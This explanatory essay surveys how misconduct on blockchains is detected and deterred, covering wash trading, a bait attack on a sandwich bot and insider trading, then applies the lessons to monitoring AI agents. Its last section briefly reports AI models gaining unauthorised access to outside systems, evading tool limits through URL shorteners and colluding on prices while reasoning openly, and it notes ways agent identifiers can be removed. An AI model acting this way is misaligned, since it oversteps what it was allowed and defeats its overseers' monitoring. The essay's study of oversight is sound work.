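A wash trader can't always control who takes the other side of an order, and an outsider who steps in breaks the loop. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that tolerates such interruptions and applies it to Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade shares that pay one dollar if an event happens. Polymarket settles its trades on Polygon, a blockchain linked to Ethereum. During the study, Polymarket charged no trading fees and didn't check identities, and users expected an airdrop that would reward past activity.

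In one market, the accounts MAY175 and MAY176 passed the same 7,291 shares back and forth in 90 trades over half an hour, until an outsider apparently intercepted an order. In another, 16 wallets passed 95 shares along a chain of 985 trades. The first wallet had bought the shares from outsiders, and the last sold them to outsiders. If an analyst counts only the trades among the 16 wallets, the first appears to have sold 95 more shares than it bought, and the last to have bought 95 more than it sold.

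Sirolly and colleagues therefore look at whether a wallet closes its positions and whether its trading partners do the same. The score of wallet i is

xᵢ = ½ (aᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼ xⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the share of the wallet's volume in markets where it closed a position at least once, and bᵢⱼ is the share of its volume traded with wallet j. A position counts as closed once the wallet has reduced it by at least 99.5% from its peak. Each score depends on the others, so the program recalculates them all until they settle.

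Two wallets that close every position and trade only with each other both score 1. A market maker, which earns money by constantly offering to buy and sell, may also close every position, but it trades with anyone. If its partners' scores average 0.4, it scores ½ (1 + 0.4) = 0.7.

The method flags a trade if both wallets' scores reach a threshold between 0.8 and 0.99. For each market, it chooses the threshold at which the wallets above it trade least with those below it. If more than 10% of the high scorers' volume involves low scorers at every threshold, it flags nothing in that market. This condition protects market makers, because the scores alone might not. The average score across all Polymarket volume was 0.747, so a market maker that closed every position and traded with average partners would score about 0.87, which is above the lowest possible threshold.

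From November 2022 to October 2025, the method flagged 24.2% of all shares traded. The weekly figure peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, stayed below 5% for most of summer 2025 and rose to about 20% that October. These are percentages of shares, not of money, and some shares cost a tenth of a cent. In a market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would become president of Romania, the method flagged 98.5% of the 326.5 million shares traded, but all trades there totaled only $2.6 million.

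False volume matters on a prediction market because people often treat a busy market's price as the judgement of a large crowd. Yash Kanoria, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that wash trading "doesn't add liquidity or information to the market". By default, Polymarket's home page also ranks markets by recent volume, so wash traders can influence which questions visitors see first.

### How far to trust the estimate

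Sirolly and colleagues had no ground truth, so they looked for groups of wallets with other signs of a common owner, such as direct payments between wallets, similar names and nearly identical trading records. They then checked how much of each group's internal trading their method had flagged, and ran an adapted version of Victor and Weintraud's loop method for comparison. The table lists five of their 18 groups.

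| Group | Wallets | Trading inside the group | Flagged by the network method | Flagged by the loop method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zhongxin | 492 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Fantasy | 514 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 5.7% |
| Lander | 109,142 | 94.1% | 93.3% | 0.0% |
| TwoTrade | 890 | 99.8% | 8.7% | 72.2% |
| monasa | 1,816 | 95.1% | 0.0% | 30.0% |

The network method usually does much better than the loop method, but it sometimes fails. The central wallet in the monasa group always kept at least 3,000 shares while it traded millions, so the method did not count it as closing its position. When an outsider intercepted a trade, some TwoTrade wallets were left holding shares, which lowered the whole group's scores. Across all of Polymarket, the network method flagged 80.5% of the volume that the loop method found, while the loop method flagged only 26.5% of the volume that the network method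 found.

These checks are better evidence about missed wash trades than about false alarms. They also aren't fully independent of the method, because the researchers found some group members by looking for wallets that traded frequently with known members, which is close to what the method measures. The researchers also chose two of the threshold settings partly because these flagged suspicious-looking clusters in a set of example markets. The method found almost no wash trading before June 2024, which is a better sign that false alarms are limited. If it regularly mistook ordinary trading for wash trading, it should have flagged more in those months.

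Innocent traders can still resemble wash traders. Market makers open and close positions all day. Sirolly and colleagues also mention two of the largest traders in a 2012 election market, who closed more than half of their positions within the same second because they were arbitraging. In a market with few participants, two strangers can trade with each other several times. The method guards against this by using each wallet's behaviour across all markets, which helps less with a wallet that has traded in only one or two.

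Estimates of wash trading in Polymarket's 2024 presidential market depended heavily on the method. Fortune (2024) reported that Chaos Labs, a research firm, considered about a third of the market's volume likely to be wash trading. Sirolly and colleagues' method flagged none of the trades on whether Donald Trump or Kamala Harris would win, because no threshold separated the two groups of wallets well enough. Its result is therefore not evidence that the trading was genuine. Estimates for other exchanges vary just as widely. For 2024, the analysis firm Chainalysis put suspected wash trading on selected blockchains at up to $2.57 billion, but a rule based on matching purchases and sales gave about $704 million, according to Economy Middle East's *Suspected wash trading on blockchains estimated at $2.57 billion in trading volume*.

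### A token made by the FBI

In 2024 the FBI commissioned a token called NexFundAI, with a website that advertised investments in AI start-ups, to investigate firms that sold fake trading volume. People posing as the token's promoters asked these firms for help. One firm, CLS Global, which was registered in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to trade the token for a fee of 4,000 dollars a month.

The *Complaint* (2024) filed by the SEC, the American securities regulator, describes how CLS Global gave the supposed promoters a list of the 30 addresses it would trade from. Between 23 August and 18 September 2024, those addresses made 740 of the token's 827 transactions and nearly 595,000 dollars of its 605,000 dollars in volume, or 98%. Their 374 purchases and 366 sales were almost equal in total value. Researchers hardly ever have records for which someone outside the firm knew, before the first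 trade, which addresses belonged to it and what they were for.

CLS Global traded through a pool on Uniswap, so none of its addresses sold directly to another. The methods used on IDEX and Polymarket require data on who traded with whom, but in a pool every trader's counterparty is the pool itself. An analyst would have to look at funding, timing and the balance of purchases and sales instead.

Kaiko, a company that sells market data, looked for signs of wash trading in the token's records after the charges became public (*Data Reveals Wash Trading on Crypto Markets*, 2024). It traced tokens from the issuer to one market maker's wallet and from there to dozens of others. About 28% of the 485 wallets in its sample, or roughly 136, had received their first funds in the same block as at least five others. Daily purchases and sales were nearly equal, and two addresses that had never dealt with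 each other made identical trades for a month. All of this fits wash trading, but Kaiko already knew of the charges, and its analysis can't show how often the same signs would appear in an honest market. The 136 wallets also far outnumber CLS Global's 30. The others may have belonged to two more firms that prosecutors charged over the same token, or to people with no part in the scheme.

The investigators learned much more from conversations and documents. A later press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm Agrees to Plead Guilty to Charges* (2025), describes what CLS Global admitted.

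| Question | What the ledger showed | What the investigators learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who traded? | Many addresses, some with linked funding | CLS Global listed its addresses in advance |
| Which volume was artificial? | Every trade, but no label for any of them | By 30 August, the firm's own report counted $210,123 as "generated" and $7,738 as "organic" |
| Why use many addresses? | No reason | To trade "from multiple wallets so it's not visible" |
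| What was the purpose? | Nearly equal purchases and sales | To make the token look "organic" so that people would want to trade it |
| Did the firm know what it was doing? | Nothing | An employee said, "I know that it's wash trading" |

Gotbit, another firm charged in the operation, allegedly kept similar accounts. Its spreadsheets compared "Created Volume" with "Market Volume", according to *Eighteen Individuals and Entities Charged in International Operation Targeting Widespread Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2024). Companies that sell fake volume need to know how much they have created, if only to report to their clients, so their private files contain the labels that outside researchers lack.

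CLS Global pleaded guilty to wire fraud and conspiracy. In April 2025 a court ordered it to pay $428,059 and put it on probation for three years, prosecutors announced in *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm Sentenced for Cryptocurrency "Wash Trading"*.

### Bait for a trading bot

Wash traders mostly try to deceive people, or programs that rank markets and hand out rewards. An attacker can also try to deceive a trading bot. The bot's past trades are public, so anyone can study which opportunities it takes and then create one to lure it, much as the Peraire-Bueno brothers did with their bait transactions.

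On 20 June 2026, an attacker emptied the accounts of jaredfromsubway.eth, the sandwich bot that Luo and colleagues call Jared. *The Predator Becomes the Prey*, by the blockchain security firm Blockaid, describes the method. The attacker created imitations of well-known tokens, and pools whose prices offered a small profit to anyone trading through them. To make these trades, the bot had to let the attacker's contracts move some of its real tokens. Such permissions, called approvals, are routine when trading on a DEX, and they stay open until someone uses or cancels them. The attacker let the bot profit repeatedly, in growing amounts, while it granted 423 approvals in 42 transactions. The attacker later used the open approvals to take the bot's holdings in one transaction.

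Blockaid puts the loss at about $7.5 million, while some reports gave figures as high as $15 million. The amounts on the chain support Blockaid's figure. The attacker took 1,475 wrapped ETH, a token worth the same as ETH, and about $4.9 million in dollar-linked tokens. The total would reach $15 million only if one ETH were worth about $6,800. The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026) reports that the attacker converted everything into about 4,427 ETH. The $4.9 million therefore bought about 2,950 ETH at around $1,660 each, and at that price the whole loss was roughly $7.4 million.

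The bot's profits on the bait trades were real, and so were the approvals. The imitation tokens had false names, such as "Wrapped Ether", but the ledger only guarantees that a contract uses a name, not that the name is accurate. The bot's software apparently calculated whether each trade would leave it with more than it had before. The answer was correct every time, but the calculation left out what the attacker could do later with the approvals.

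Such attacks go back at least to 2021. *MEV Is a Trap and the Smartest Bots Are the Prey*, a post on Flashbots' research forum, describes attacks in which the trap was a token, a pool, or an address due to receive part of the bot's profit. When the trap was the address, the token and the pool were ordinary, so a bot that checked only those would have found nothing wrong. The post puts the losses from 2021 to 2025 at 2.76 million dollars or more, well under half of what jaredfromsubway.eth lost in a single day.

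The research behind the post, *Insecurity Through Obscurity* (2025), started with 65.8 million transactions sent to 6,554 bot contracts. The researchers kept those in which a contract unknown to the bot called it, after which the bot's tokens moved or the bot approved a transfer. This left 164,404 candidates, too many to check by hand, so they searched for one particular sign of an attack and confirmed all 104 matches by hand. They say they weren't trying to find every case. The other 164,300 candidates may include different types of attack, so 104 is a minimum, not an estimate of how common such attacks are.

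### When the deception becomes visible

Some evidence of the June attack was on the chain before the loss. According to Blockaid, the attacker's 66 imitation tokens shared the same code, which included a hidden function that let only the attacker withdraw other people's tokens. A legitimate token doesn't need such a function, so the code is strong evidence of intent, much stronger than a pattern of trades that could have several explanations. To prevent the loss, someone would have had to read the code before the attacker took the money. The last round of bait left only about six blocks, or a little over a minute, to do so, although earlier rounds left more time.

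It is unclear whether anyone did. Blockaid writes in one place that it had flagged the attacker's contracts "before the final drain" and in another that it flagged them as the attack was unfolding. It does not say when it issued the warning. Its public alert named the transaction that took the money, so at least that alert came too late for the bot. Blockaid also uses the case to advertise a product that blocks approvals to suspicious contracts, which is a reason to want the exact time before accepting its claim of an early warning.

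The forum post advises operators to simulate every transaction and compare their balances before and after. That can catch a trap that takes the money at once, but it would not have caught the June attack, because each bait trade slightly increased the bot's balance. To catch that attack, the operator would also have to compare approvals in the simulation and have a rule for which ones are acceptable.

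Other deceptions can be detected only afterwards. *Insecurity Through Obscurity* confirmed each of its 104 cases by checking that tokens had reached the attacker's accounts, so its method could not have warned the victims. A wash trade also looks like an ordinary purchase until the matching sale takes place. Sirolly and colleagues could score wallets accurately because they had up to three years of trades. A buyer who looks at the volume on the first day has almost none of that evidence.

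Whether deception can be detected without evidence of intent depends partly on which innocent explanations can be ruled out. NexFundAI was an easy case. The token had only one market, so the trades couldn't have been arbitrage between exchanges. The pool already offered to buy and sell at any time, so it didn't need a market maker. Balanced trading in a pool also loses money. A CLS Global employee had estimated that $200,000 of volume might cost $30,000 in fees. Someone who keeps paying such costs presumably expects a return from somewhere else, even if the chain doesn't show where.

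If NexFundAI had also traded on a company-run exchange, the same purchases and sales could have been the on-chain half of a CEX-DEX arbitrage. An honest arbitrage firm might have used several addresses and funded them from one wallet. To tell honest arbitrage from deception, an analyst would have needed the firm's trades on the other exchange or its messages to its client.

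## What happens after misconduct is seen

The sandwich bot jaredfromsubway.eth has operated publicly since February 2023. Etherscan labels its contract by name, and its two versions have handled 6.4 million transactions, according to Protos' *MEV bot JaredFromSubway.eth loses $7.5M to approvals honeypot*. Blockaid estimates that the bot made 70% of all sandwich attacks on Ethereum, but does not give the period or explain its method. Greenfield Capital's *The State of Ethereum Block Building Since 2024* (2026) compares searchers by the priority fees they pay, and also describes this bot as having long dominated the sandwich market.

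In May 2026 the bot sandwiched a swap by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. The Block reports that the bot committed more than $1.14 million to get ahead of a trade worth a few dollars. No authority intervened. The bot's largest known loss came a month later, to the thief who used imitation tokens as bait.

### What the bot earned

Anyone can add up the bot's revenue, but its profit is much smaller. In its first ten weeks, to 8 May 2023, it took in $40.6 million and made a profit of $6.3 million, about 16% of its revenue, according to EigenPhi figures in CoinMarketCap's *EigenPhi*. By the time ForkLog published *MEV Bot Emerges as Ethereum's Top Gas Consumer*, the bot had spent 77,115 ETH on gas, worth $176.7 million when it paid. ForkLog also quotes an X account in the bot's name that claimed to make "hundreds of ETH daily". This is poor evidence, because a representative of the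 bot said in 2023 that it had no public social media accounts, and at least one later account was probably an impostor's.

EigenPhi's profit figures can also be badly wrong. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, a post on Flashbots' forum, examined its dashboard in March 2026. The dashboard listed a 30-day profit of $4.749 million for all sandwich bots, of which three attacks accounted for $4.70 million. In one of them, a user had spent $1.44 on an obscure token, and the dashboard listed a profit of $1.79 million for the bot. The token's contract took a 90% fee on every trade, so the bot held almost none of the tokens that the dashboard had valued, and its real profit was about zero.

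Correcting the three errors cuts the average profit per attack from $76 to less than $1. Together, all sandwich bots made roughly $50,000 that month after paying $1.4 million in fees and tips. They therefore kept about three cents of each dollar, and most of the rest went to builders and validators or was destroyed as base fees. This means some of the firms best placed to refuse sandwich attacks earn money by accepting them.

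### Why exposure did not stop it

Detection means finding out that an act took place and what kind it was. Attribution means finding the person responsible. Prevention stops the act or its damage, and deterrence makes people decide not to attempt it. A conventional bot doesn't weigh the risk of punishment, so deterrence has to work on its operator.

A simple model from the economics of crime shows how detection can be perfect and still deter nobody. Someone who cares only about money will hold back if

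d · a · s · F > G

Here G is the gain, F is the penalty, d is the chance of detection, a is the chance that investigators then identify the culprit, and s is the chance that an identified culprit is punished. Suppose detection is certain, one culprit in ten is identified, and half of those are punished. The overall chance of punishment is 5%, so the penalty would have to exceed 20 times the gain. If a or s is zero, no penalty is large enough.

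For jaredfromsubway.eth, d is close to 1, but the other two chances are small. The operator is pseudonymous, and no court has settled whether sandwiching a public order is illegal. *Judge Acquits Brothers in $25M Ethereum MEV Exploit Case* (Thompson, 2026) reported in November that the Peraire-Bueno brothers had been acquitted, but their case concerned a different act. No one has clear power to shut the bot out either. An exchange contract trades with any address that calls it, and a builder that refuses the bot's bundles loses the income to one that accepts them. Users can protect themselves, and many have moved to private channels.

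After the June theft, the operator, like the bot's victims, had no name for the person who had taken their money. Protos reports that the operator sent the thief a message in a transaction from the bot's own address, which let readers distinguish it from the bounty offers that an impostor was posting on X. The operator began with "Well played", asked for 2,150 ETH back within 48 hours, and threatened legal action, but would probably have to reveal their own name to sue. Other users wrote to the thief on-chain, saying that the bot had sandwiched them and asking for a share. Blockaid reports that nobody recovered any of the money.

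### The Coinbase insider-trading case

Public records helped convict Ishan Wahi, a product manager at Coinbase, a large American exchange. A token's price usually rises when Coinbase announces that it will list it, and Wahi knew which tokens were coming. *Three Charged In First Ever Cryptocurrency Insider Trading Tipping Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, sets out the July 2022 charges that Wahi tipped off his brother Nikhil and a friend, Sameer Ramani. The two bought at least 25 assets before at least 14 announcements and gained about $1.5 million.

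On 11 April 2022, Coinbase named dozens of tokens it was considering. The next day, a well-known Twitter account pointed to an Ethereum wallet that had bought hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of tokens from the list about 24 hours before Coinbase published it. Ramani was behind the purchases. Coinbase replied that it was already investigating, so the tweet may not have started its inquiry, but it probably helped bring in prosecutors. They opened their own investigation that month after complaints on social media, according to InvestmentNews' *Ex-Coinbase manager arrested in crypto insider trading case*.

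The scheme had begun by June 2021, so suspicious trades had been on the chain for about ten months before the tweet. A public record doesn't guarantee that anyone will look at the right wallet. This wallet was easier to notice than most because it had bought several of the listed tokens at once and because observers could compare its purchases with the exact time of Coinbase's announcement.

The purchases alone could have come from a trader who was good at guessing Coinbase's plans. To show that they came from a leak, the investigators needed private records. The SEC (2022) complaint describes a token called POWR, whose listing Coinbase announced on 15 November 2021. Minutes after Wahi received confirmation of the listing, he called his brother Nikhil. The blockchain does not record that call, only the trades that followed. Two minutes before the announcement, an address that Nikhil controlled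 bought 18,413 POWR for about $7,000, and exchanged them almost immediately afterwards for about $10,050 in another asset.

Much of the other evidence came from Coinbase's files. Ishan Wahi had signed the company's trading policy, which prohibited employees from sharing such information even with their families. He belonged to a restricted Slack channel where staff discussed launch times, and when colleagues asked to add engineers, he suggested keeping to "a tighter circle". Bank and exchange records showed transfers between the brothers, including $19,500 in crypto assets that Nikhil sent to Ishan's Coinbase account six days after the April announcement. That transfer alone proves little, because brothers may send each other money for many reasons.

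Subpoenas, or legal demands for evidence, worked less well on the suspects. Ishan invoked his right not to incriminate himself, and Nikhil refused to respond to the SEC's demand for documents. Ishan had also used a phone with a foreign number and apps such as WhatsApp, which US phone companies don't log. The case was still much easier than one against an unknown operator, because Coinbase knew who had access to the secret and could call its own employee to a meeting.

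On 11 May, Coinbase invited Wahi to the meeting, which gave him five days' warning. He sent a photograph of the message to both of the others. On the evening of 15 May he bought a one-way ticket to India, but law enforcement stopped him before he could board. He later pleaded guilty, and in May 2023, 13 months after the tweet, a judge sentenced him to two years in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Former Coinbase Insider Sentenced In First Ever Cryptocurrency Insider Trading Case*).

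Investigators had linked the wallets to Ramani. But Fortune (2024) reported that he was still at large in March 2024, when a federal court entered a final judgment against him in the SEC's civil case.

The culprits in this case were people acting on tips, not autonomous bots. They knew the chain was public and regularly created new wallets and used exchange accounts in other people's names. Visibility seems to have changed how they traded without stopping them. The conviction may have deterred other employees, but nobody can measure that from one case.

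### From preparation to alarm

Thirteen months can be fast enough to punish a person, but a theft from a trading bot takes one block, so a monitor has to act during the preparation to prevent the loss. CertiK's *JaredFromSubway MEV bot Incident Analysis* gives the block numbers for two steps of the June attack, which can be converted into times at 12 seconds per block.

| Visible step | Time before the theft | Source |
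| --- | --- | --- |
| The attacker deploys imitation tokens | Up to several weeks | The Block |
| The bot takes its first bait | 6,271 blocks, about 21 hours | CertiK |
| The attacker starts leaving approvals open | 268 blocks, about 54 minutes | CertiK |
| The bot takes its last bait | About 6 blocks, or 72 seconds | Blockaid |

Protos gives a shorter duration of 97 blocks, or about 19 minutes, for the whole baiting campaign. It cites a report by the developer banteg, who may have counted from a later step.

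The 21 hours are less useful than they look because the imitation tokens behaved normally at first. When the bot approved a transfer, the contract carried it out and used up the approval. The attacker later added a switch that worked for one block at a time, and paid to place a transaction just before a bait trade to turn it on. For that block, the contract gave the bot imitation tokens without taking the real ones, so the approval stayed open.

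This also makes simulating each trade first a weaker defence. A simulation that left out the attacker's transaction would have shown the approval being used up as usual. The bot's operator needed to check again after each trade and cancel any remaining approval. CertiK says the bot never did this. An automatic check would have had up to 54 minutes to work, which is plenty for a program but not for a person who has to notice a warning, understand it and decide what to do.

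An operator can also prevent the loss without detecting an attack, by letting a bot grant approvals only to contracts on a fixed list, as Blockaid recommends. But sandwich bots make money from obscure tokens. By 25 April 2023, jaredfromsubway.eth had used about 7,082 different tokens in its attacks, according to EigenPhi. A list short enough for someone to vet would have excluded much of that trade.

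Alert services have sometimes detected attacks before any money was taken. Blockaid reports that it flagged an attacker's preparations against Aztec Connect, a retired rollup, about six minutes before the theft, which still went ahead. Six minutes' warning helps only if someone on duty can pause the contract or move the funds, and Blockaid doesn't mention anyone trying to do either. In the June attack, the first public warning that The Block identifies came from an analyst called Specter, who spotted the loss after it had happened.

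An alarm can still help during a slow theft, such as the eight-minute attack on the sBOLD vault, but the theft in June took only one transaction. Bots can react within seconds, as Yoink did when it took rsETH before a thief could, but then another unknown operator holds the money.

Stolen funds can be frozen only while they are in tokens that someone has the power to block. The companies that issue USDC and USDT can stop an address from moving them, but nobody can do this with ETH. Nearly two thirds of the June loss was in USDC and USDT until the attacker exchanged them for ETH. CertiK traced 3,000 ETH to Tornado Cash, a mixer, and another 1,422 ETH into DAI, a dollar-linked token. The DAI was still in a known wallet when CertiK wrote. Anyone can watch that wallet, but doing so has not recovered the money.

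### Spam on Base

A blockchain's operators can instead change the rules so that unwanted behaviour pays less. They don't have to identify a culprit, prove intent or act within minutes.

Bots flood Base with transactions that search for arbitrage as they run, and most find none. Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling*, published in 2025, counts a transaction as spam if it queries exchange prices at least four times but moves no tokens. One bot it describes made 12 cents from a successful arbitrage, paid 2 cents in fees, and sent about 350 failed transactions for each success. It used about 132 million gas per success, while a simple two-step arbitrage needs about 200,000.

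Across a million blocks in February 2025, spam accounted for about 56% of the gas used on Base but only 14% of the fees. Adding capacity had not helped much. Base processed 15 million gas per second in November 2024, of which 12 million was not spam. Over the next four months, the total rose by 11 million gas per second, and nearly all of the increase was spam.

Flashbots attributed more than 80% of the spam to two operators, although it seemed to come from many sources because the bots kept switching to new contracts. Flashbots traced the ETH that the contracts sent out after successful trades, found that many paid the same "profit-taking" addresses, and grouped the contracts by those addresses. A shared payout address is fairly strong evidence of a common operator, since operators have little reason to send their profits to a competitor. Bots that hide this link would appear as separate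 operators, so the market could be even more concentrated.

Even knowing this, Base has no easy remedy. The two operators pay for their failed transactions and break no rule of the network. If Base blocked their contracts, they could deploy new ones, as they already do. A ban on spam would be easy to evade, because Flashbots' rule excludes any transaction that moves a token. A bot could add a tiny transfer, which Flashbots concedes would be "trivial".

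Flashbots proposes an auction for the right to trade directly behind a user. Searchers would inspect pending transactions inside trusted execution environments, which would stop them from front-running or leaking what they saw. They would then have no reason to search by trial and error. Flashbots designs such systems, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its measurements don't depend on whether its auction would work.

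### Did Timeboost reduce spam?

In a related change, Arbitrum's Timeboost auction has sold a 200-millisecond head start over other traders since 17 April 2025. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (Capponi and Zhu, 2025) studies whether this reduced the number of duplicate transactions that traders send in the hope that one arrives first.

Their model has N traders competing for a prize worth V. Each copy of a transaction costs C and reaches the network after a random delay, so a trader's chance of winning is its share of all the copies sent. Traders add copies until another one would cost more than it is expected to earn. Together they send

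K = ((N − 1) / N) · (V / C)

copies. With five traders, a prize of $10 and a cost of 2 cents per copy, K is 400, or 80 copies each. Each trader spends $1.60 for a one-in-five chance at $10, which is worth $2. If the cost per copy falls to 1 cent, they send 800 copies. This helps to explain why cheap capacity on Base attracted so much spam.

The formula also shows why punishing one culprit may achieve little. If an authority removed one of the five traders and nobody took its place, the other four would still send 375 copies in total, only 6% fewer. If traders instead bid for a head start, those who lose the auction win the prize less often with the same number of copies, so they send fewer. The auction's winner sends more than the losers do, but the total falls, and traders spend money on bids that would otherwise have gone to failed transactions.

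To test this, Capponi and Zhu compared Arbitrum with four other networks (Base, Optimism, Polygon and Avalanche) for the two months before and the two months after the launch. They looked for transactions with the same sender, recipient, amount and input data within two seconds, and counted every copy after the first as a repeat. Relative to the other networks, repeated transactions on Arbitrum fell by about 0.70 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. Combined revenue from failed duplicates and the auction rose by about 0.71.

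The separate before-and-after comparison on Arbitrum alone is easier to interpret. Repeated transactions fell by about 44% after adjusting for trading volume and Ethereum's fees. They fell by about 36% after also adjusting for Arbitrum's own fees and the volatility of ETH, with a 95% interval from a 60% fall to a 2% rise. The second estimate may understate the effect, because spam pushes up Arbitrum's fees and adjusting for them can hide part of the fall.

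The comparison with other networks assumes that, without Timeboost, spam on Arbitrum would have followed the same trend as theirs. This is hard to verify with only one network that changed its rules and four that didn't. Flashbots found that spam on Base stopped absorbing most new capacity after the end of February 2025, probably because trading in speculative tokens had cooled. Base therefore had its own shock early in the study period, and a similar one on Arbitrum in April could be mistaken for the effect of Timeboost.

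The count also misses some competition. If a trader replaces a pending transaction with a new version, the old version leaves no record. The test would also miss a bot that spreads its copies over several addresses or changes the input data slightly each time. If Timeboost led bots to do more of this, the measured fall would be larger than the real one. A real reduction is likely given Capponi and Zhu's evidence, but its size is uncertain.

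Their data end in June 2025, long before one reseller began placing most of the auction's winning bids. Auction prices fell in February 2026, so the gain in revenue looks less durable. The reduction in spam could last longer because it depends on the head start, not its price. When a reseller shares the head start, its customers have to race each other again. But in Capponi and Zhu's model, sharing priority among more traders can further reduce the total number of copies if there are many traders overall. Nobody has yet tested that prediction on data from after the reseller took over.

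## What carries over to monitoring AI agents

In the NexFundAI and Coinbase cases, investigators had a public record of the trades but needed messages and company files to prove what the trades were for. Applying that experience to AI agents requires an argument by analogy:

1. Public blockchains give outsiders an unusually good action log.
2. Even with that log, outsiders often can't tell who acted, for what purpose, or what the same people did off-chain.
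3. Outsiders who monitor AI agents will have the same difficulties.
4. Therefore action logs alone won't be enough to monitor AI agents.

The first premise is true. Nobody keeps anything comparable to a blockchain's single, ordered list of transactions for what AI agents do on websites, in email accounts or in company databases.

Good evidence supports the second premise, although most of it comes from conventional bots and the premise does not hold for some misconduct. Analysts can recognise an ordinary sandwich attack from blockchain records alone.

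The third premise is the weakest, because some of the difficulties come from how blockchains work. An Ethereum address comes without a name, and the blockchain doesn't record a bot's inputs. A company that sells access to an AI model usually has its customers' payment details and can store the model's inputs.

The conclusion is still right, but it applies only to monitoring that relies on actions alone. Monitors of AI agents may be able to get other records, which differ greatly in what they add.

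### Where AI agents are easier to monitor

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "deployer" for a company that runs an AI system and offers it to users. A deployer can in principle see everything an agent receives and produces, including its instructions, the pages it reads and its failed attempts. By contrast, most failed attempts on Ethereum never reach the chain.

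Stored instructions can change how an investigator interprets an action. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The owner of one of these systems would have seen a break-in in the server's log and might have suspected a hostile customer. Anthropic's transcripts show that Claude was taking a security test. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had mistakenly connected the test to the real internet. The access was still unauthorised, but the instructions make it unlikely that anyone intended to attack that organisation.

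A deployer can also rerun an agent. Suppose an agent emailed a customer's private file to a stranger after reading a web page. An investigator could run the agent 100 times with that page and 100 times without it. If the agent sends the file in 30 of the runs with the page and one of the runs without it, the page probably contributed to the leak. Replaying a block without a sandwich bot is similar, but a language model's output is partly random, so the investigator gets a rate instead of a single answer. With 100 runs, a rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

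Rerunning an agent won't always reproduce what it did. The company may have retired the model, and the websites the agent used may have changed. The investigator also has to run the agent somewhere it can't do the same damage again, and it may behave differently there. Still, outsiders can't even attempt a rerun of most of the trading bots that Luo and colleagues examined, because the program making the decisions was on the operator's own computer.

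### Where AI agents are harder to monitor

A swap on a DEX changes a few balances according to a known formula, but no formula gives the harm that results when an AI agent writes to a customer, edits a program or fills in a form. Analysts already need a separate template for each swap format, and a monitor for general-purpose agents would have to interpret actions on any website or program the agents can use.

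The same action can also be harmless or harmful depending on rules that the log may not include. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude used URL shorteners to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. Opening a shortened link is normal, so a reader of the log would have to know the tool's limits to recognise that Claude was evading them.

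Mistakes on a blockchain often do more harm than mistakes with ordinary web services. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) contrasts irreversible transactions with requests to such services, which do little harm when wrong and are easy to repeat or undo. But its example of a web service is a weather report, and an agent that sends an email or submits a form can't reliably undo that either.

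Logs of AI agents are usually private, so outsiders depend on what the deployer chooses to publish. The deployer may not have the whole record either. A user can run a downloadable model on their own computer, or build an agent from several companies' systems, in which case each company sees only part of what the agent does. Similarly, an analyst who relies on blockchain records sees only the on-chain half of a CEX-DEX arbitrage.

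*Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design agents to record their activities automatically, which arguably makes an agent's actions easier to follow than a human's. Automatic recording solves the problem of missing data, but someone still has to read the records. The paper finds that visibility remains limited in practice, partly because agents work at a speed and scale that ordinary monitoring can't handle.

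### What each further record would add

| Record | What it could add to a list of actions | What could still be missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent identifier | Whether an AI agent sent a request, and which one | Agents whose operators remove or never attach the identifier |
| Deployer's activity log | Instructions, inputs and failed attempts | What the user did through other companies |
| Log kept by the website or service | What the action changed there | Why the agent did it |
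| Operator registration | Who is responsible, and for how many agents | Operators who use front companies or don't register |
| Reasoning text | The reasons the model wrote down | Influences that the model didn't write down |
| Access to the decision policy | What the agent would do in other situations | Private agreements between operators |

Chan and colleagues propose agent identifiers, which are labels attached to some of an agent's outputs. When an agent contacts a website, the label can be a line in the request header. It can indicate only that an AI agent is involved, or it can point to a particular agent and a file about it, called an agent card. The card might list the developer, the user, the agent's goals and permissions, and safety test results. A bank could then refuse requests from agents that hadn't passed a security test, and a regulator investigating a scam could find out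 which deployer to contact.

An identifier is reliable only if somebody checks it. Anyone can register an "AI agent" under ERC-8004 without having one, so relying on labels that operators write themselves is risky. A request without an identifier may still come from an agent whose operator has removed the label.

Both the deployer and the services an agent uses can keep activity logs. Chan and colleagues suggest logging the agent's tool use, its written reasoning and changes to its memory, with more detail where the risk is higher. Investigators may have to combine several logs, because an agent can start other agents to do part of its task. They may also need old logs, since some harm appears only after the agent has stopped running. For example, an agent that screens job applicants could be biased for years before anyone notices.

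Algithami proposes two further records for agents that trade on blockchains. One would state the user's goal before the transaction, and the other would list the rules the system checked before allowing it. Together they could help an investigator tell whether the user requested a trade or the agent exceeded its instructions. They are better evidence if the system writes them before the trade than if the operator can write them afterwards.

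An agent's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than it may seem. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) found that a language model in simulated markets could describe its reasoning accurately and still keep prices above the competitive level.

Real-time monitoring doesn't require anyone to keep a log. A program checks each action as it happens and can block it, much as a filter can delete an abusive message without storing the conversation. This kind of monitoring works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit. Chan and colleagues also suggest that correlated price movements could indicate collusion, but Xu and colleagues' later work on block builders shows how often innocent bidders would trigger such an alarm. Two copies of one model can also behave alike without any contact.

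### Registering operators

A regulator can require firms to identify themselves instead of using address clustering to guess how many firms are behind a hundred addresses. The CFTC, the American derivatives regulator, requires this of traders above a certain size so that it can add up each trader's activity across different accounts and brokers, as Chan and colleagues describe.

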